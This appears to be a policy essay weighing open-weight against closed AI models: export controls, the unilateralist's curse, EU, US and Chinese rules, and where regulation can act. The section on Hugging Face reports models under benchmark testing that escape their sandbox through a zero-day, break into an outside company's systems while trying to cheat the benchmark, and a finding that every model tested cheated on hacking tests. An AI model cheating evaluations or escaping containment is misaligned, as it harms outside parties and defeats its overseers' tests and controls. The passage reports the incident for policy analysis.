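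*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, 2023) proposes ways to pursue the goals of open-sourcing without publishing the riskiest models: giving independent researchers deeper access, rewarding people who report dangerous behaviour, sharing profits more widely, and letting the public take part in decisions about how companies run their models. A developer can reverse any of these steps if it goes badly. This is also a weakness for anyone worried about concentrated power, because the researchers' access and the public's role last only as long as the developer, or a law, keeps them in place.

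### Losing a closed model overnight

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. Businesses that relied on either model lost access through no fault of their own. By late August, Anthropic was again selling products built on Mythos 5.

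No official could have cut off access to a model that customers had already downloaded. This is probably the best recent evidence for independence from a supplier, and it doesn't depend on any claim about more people finding more bugs. The episode can also support controlled release, because officials cited security concerns and could get the models withdrawn at once since they were closed. If the officials were right about the danger, customers had to lose access for the recall to work.

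The independence that open models give their users also has limits. Airbnb uses Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in its customer service agent. Airbnb says it uses only a few Chinese models, all open and run by approved American providers. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that some people in Washington fear Beijing is trying to make American companies dependent on Chinese AI. Alibaba can't switch off the copy Airbnb uses, but it could stop publishing new versions. A business that had built everything around Qwen would then fall behind unless it moved to another model.

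### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on a benchmark broke out of their sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer system. They exploited a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers, and then got into Hugging Face's production systems. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* says they were trying to cheat on the benchmark.

The developer of a closed model can refuse bad requests, watch for abuse and cut off bad users, which is usually why people call closed models safer. None of that helped here, because there was no bad user. OpenAI was running its own models, and the victim was an outsider. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it had ever tested had tried to cheat on hacking tests.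 The institute published this on the day OpenAI confirmed the breach.

The breach is poor evidence that publishing the models would have been safer, because OpenAI could at least stop running them. If the weights had been public, anyone could have repeated the break-in on purpose, against a victim with fewer engineers than Hugging Face. The case shows that a model can harm outsiders even when its developer keeps the weights private, but it does not weaken Amodei's argument about irreversible release.

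The response to the attack is better evidence for open weights. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, but they refused because the material looked dangerous. Its staff then used open models on their own machines, including GLM-5.2, which had refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks. That lack of refusals had worried SaferAI, but it made the model useful to Hugging Face. Vetted access might have solved the problem, but only if Hugging Face had applied before the attack and the approved version had not refused the work.

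### Who profits from each position

On 27 July NVIDIA, whose chips run the downloaded models, launched an alliance to promote open weights. Thinking Machines, SpaceXAI and more than 25 other companies joined. Replit, which sells programming tools built on other companies' models, would welcome lower prices. Anthropic, like OpenAI, was preparing to go public, and free models of similar quality would cut into its profits.

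OpenAI and Google fit this pattern less well, because they signed the July letter even though they sell mostly closed models. Forlini suspects that OpenAI wanted to keep the government from choosing which models companies may offer. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had worked closely with officials before it could release GPT-5.6 Sol.

Amodei opposed a ban on open-weight AI even though he acknowledged that it would protect American laboratories from competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. This counts somewhat in his favour. But his alternative, mandatory tests, also partly serves his own interests, because it would burden a small developer of open models much more than a company that already employs a large testing staff.

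### When the most optimistic developer decides

Power is dangerously concentrated when too few people can decide on release, but letting too many people decide creates the opposite problem, which Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. If each member of a group can take an irreversible step alone, the step happens as soon as one member thinks it is a good idea, so the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

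Suppose that ten developers each hold a model that nobody should publish, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one releases the model. With three developers the chance of release would be about 14%, and with fifty it would be about 92%.

A harmful release can happen even when no developer is reckless. Suppose a release would do one unit of harm overall, and each developer's estimate of its value is off by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit. A single developer would mistake the release for a benefit about 16% of the time. With ten developers, the chance that at least one makes that mistake is 82%. If they averaged their estimates before anyone acted, the chance of a wrong release would fall below one in a thousand, because the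 average would combine information spread across all ten companies.

These figures assume that the developers' mistakes are independent, but they often aren't. If all ten rely on the same flawed test, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a release may be much closer to 5% than to 40%. The true figure for AI developers is probably in between, since they read the same research but build and test their own systems.

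Withholding a technology can fail if anyone else who has it publishes, a problem that predates AI. Leo Szilard's plan to delay papers on fission ended in 1939 when Frédéric Joliot refused to take part. In 2019 Connor Leahy decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2, but two students at Brown University published theirs, so his decision didn't prevent anyone from getting the technology.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed that people in this position should lean towards what the group would decide. A developer about to be the first to publish should ask why others with similar models haven't. But a company may keep its weights private simply to make money, in which case that choice is weak evidence of danger.

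Giving every developer a veto would replace the curse with the opposite problem. If ten developers must all agree to a harmless and useful release, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 40% chance that somebody blocks it. With a single regulator, the chance of either error doesn't grow with the number of developers, but the regulator can still make mistakes and pursue its own interests, so the people who lost access to Fable 5 in June may not see this as much of an improvement.

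Publishing a model also lets more people decide what gets released. Few people could have released GLM-5.3 before Z.ai published it, but afterwards anyone who downloaded it could remove its refusals and share the result. One person doing so was enough to make the modified model available to others.

### What the law exempts

Laws differ greatly in how they treat published weights.

The European Union's AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers can skip the documentation but not the other two. To qualify, they must publish the weights and let people use, change and share the model freely, so a licence that forbids commercial use isn't enough.

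The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". Under the Act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The European Commission may ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. The developer can shut off a model it hosts, but not copies that people have already downloaded.

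The Act is also poorly suited to regulating people who modify a model. The Commission's guidelines generally treat them as developers with duties only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing Llama 2's refusals took far less.

American export rules go further in favour of publication. Cremean (2026) explains that export controls restrict the movement of goods, technology and information across borders, but the US rules have long excluded most published technology and software. A rule from January 2025 would have controlled the weights of some advanced closed models but not published weights, an exclusion that *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes as the flaw in the whole system. A company could have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them worldwide. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule and formally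 rescinded it in November 2026. The imbalance remained, because the June order to Anthropic also concerned closed models.

Although the exclusion creates a loophole, it also serves a principle by keeping officials from requiring licenses for ordinary publication. Courts have held that source code can be protected speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system for them to include First Amendment protections. The judges' complaints about the encryption rules in Bernstein's case are a reasonable list of what such a system should avoid.

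State laws don't treat open models differently, and neither California nor New York requires permission to release a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. In both states, these duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company could publish a very capable model and avoid most of them.

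| Rules | Closed model offered as a service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary, plus testing and incident reports for systemic risk | No documentation duty, unless the model has systemic risk |
| US export controls | Officials have demanded a licence | Mostly outside the rules |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Safety framework and incident reports for large developers | The same |
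| China's draft export rules | Outside the rules | Licence for the most advanced models, granted automatically for open releases |

Reporting duties also work better for closed models, because a developer that hosts its model can see an attack in its own records. When people run downloaded copies, the developer may learn of an attack from the news.

### Washington after Kimi K3

Kimi K3 made these legal details politically contentious. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes the options officials were considering that July. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would block American access to their technology without a licence. Other options were limits on government purchases, regulatory pressure and cybersecurity warnings. Lawfare also mentions a push to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

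Much of the official complaint was about how Moonshot had built the model, not what people might do with it. A White House official said the company had used banned NVIDIA chips and distilled American models, but NVIDIA's chief executive disputed this (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible if Chinese companies had stolen American technology through distillation. Meanwhile, David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, was publicly praising open weights.

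Taken by itself, the case against a ban is strong. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) points out that developers elsewhere would keep using Chinese models, so a ban would take a tool away from American researchers without taking anything from attackers.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, however, argues that the industry campaign went too far by opposing rules short of a ban. It calls a ban "a terrible idea" but says developers of both open and closed models should reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Export controls would be a clumsy way to do this. Another article in Just Security argues that they would end open access, because developers would have to check who their users were, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. It recommends judging models one by one.

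Mandatory testing before release, which Amodei proposed, fits that advice and also weakens the unilateralist's curse, because one published standard would replace ten private judgements. For open weights, this means testing a retrained version of the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But an American law could compel only companies within its reach. Moonshot can publish a model from Beijing, and the US government could then act only against whoever offers it in the United States. In late July the Trump administration was close to finishing a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models before release.

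Since then the government has done less than either side expected. As of mid-October, it had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). In place of a ban, there were restrictions on government purchasing and companies' own defences. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation in ways that helped them extract Claude's reasoning.

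In November officials were discussing whether to make American companies state publicly that they use Chinese models. They hoped to discourage the models' use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Two committee chairmen in the House of Representatives had already written to Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor about their use of Chinese AI. A disclosure rule would affect many companies. In October Chinese models took the top three places on OpenRouter, a marketplace that tracks how much text each model processes, and a US government website had used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

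Disclosure would give customers useful information, particularly if a company sends their data to a provider they don't trust. It wouldn't help against hackers, because they wouldn't disclose anything.

### China's reasons for publishing

The Chinese government could stop its companies from releasing weights and so far has chosen not to. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Chinese developers have gained users, investors and goodwill abroad by releasing weights. Open release also suits companies short of chips, because people who download a model run it on their own hardware.

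Webster doubts that Beijing will close the models once dissidents start using them, as outsiders often predict. People in China have to get past several layers of identity checks and surveillance to reach a large audience online, and the strongest models need very expensive hardware to run at full capacity. He thinks a threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests is more likely to change officials' minds. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for open source and for AI to remain secure and controllable.

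On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to the state news agency Xinhua, the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict technology for finding software flaws with it, which suggests that Webster was right about cyberattacks. It is unclear how this would apply to a general model like GLM-5.3, which does both on request.

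The draft would cover large models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, had more than 2 trillion parameters (weights), or ranked among the ten most capable in the world. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, takes these thresholds from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. The last threshold is unusual because it depends on how other models rank, so a model could drop out of the top ten, and out of the rules, without becoming any less dangerous.

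AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the Chinese rules would not cover access through a website or an API, or technology that is already public. This is nearly the reverse of the American approach. In June, the United States treated the use of a hosted model as an export but did not restrict published weights. The Chinese approach makes more sense as a way to control technology that can't be taken back once it is shared.

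Under the draft, open releases would get an automatic licence, and the ministry expects to clear them almost as soon as a company files. DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly completed their registration within a week. Automatic licensing involves no safety check, but the government would learn who is about to publish what, and it could later start refusing licences. Reuters reported in July that officials had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

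### Where rules can still act

Even when a model's weights are public, most people use it through a company that hosts it. An article in Truth on the Market argues that firms that provide access to models are often in the best position to act. A company that runs GLM-5.3 for paying customers can filter requests and close accounts, just as the developer of a closed model can.

| Point of control | What a rule could require there | Who gets around it |
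|---|---|---|
| Download sites | Removing a dangerous model and copies without safeguards | People who already have the file or know someone who does |
| Companies that host models | Filters, records and checks on customers | People with enough hardware of their own |
| Companies that rent out chips | Checks on large customers | Users of small models, and customers who hide what they run |
| Businesses that use models | Disclosure, purchasing rules and liability for harm | Criminals |
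| Suppliers of DNA | Screening of orders and customers | Laboratories with their own DNA printers |
| Developers of the next model | Tests before release, limits on distillation and chips | States, and developers beyond the law's reach |

Several of these rules would stop a careless or poorly equipped user. A well-funded group with its own chips could avoid the rules in the first three rows. It would still need DNA and a laboratory to make biological weapons, so suppliers can act as a second barrier. Hacking doesn't depend on such suppliers, so the remaining protection is the patches that victims have installed.

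The American rule of November 2026 addresses the last row of the table. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. It also requires a licence to send such chips to five countries with a high risk of smuggling, including Malaysia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. The rule closes a gap that let a Chinese developer train on chips it could not buy. If it works, it may delay the successor to Kimi K3.
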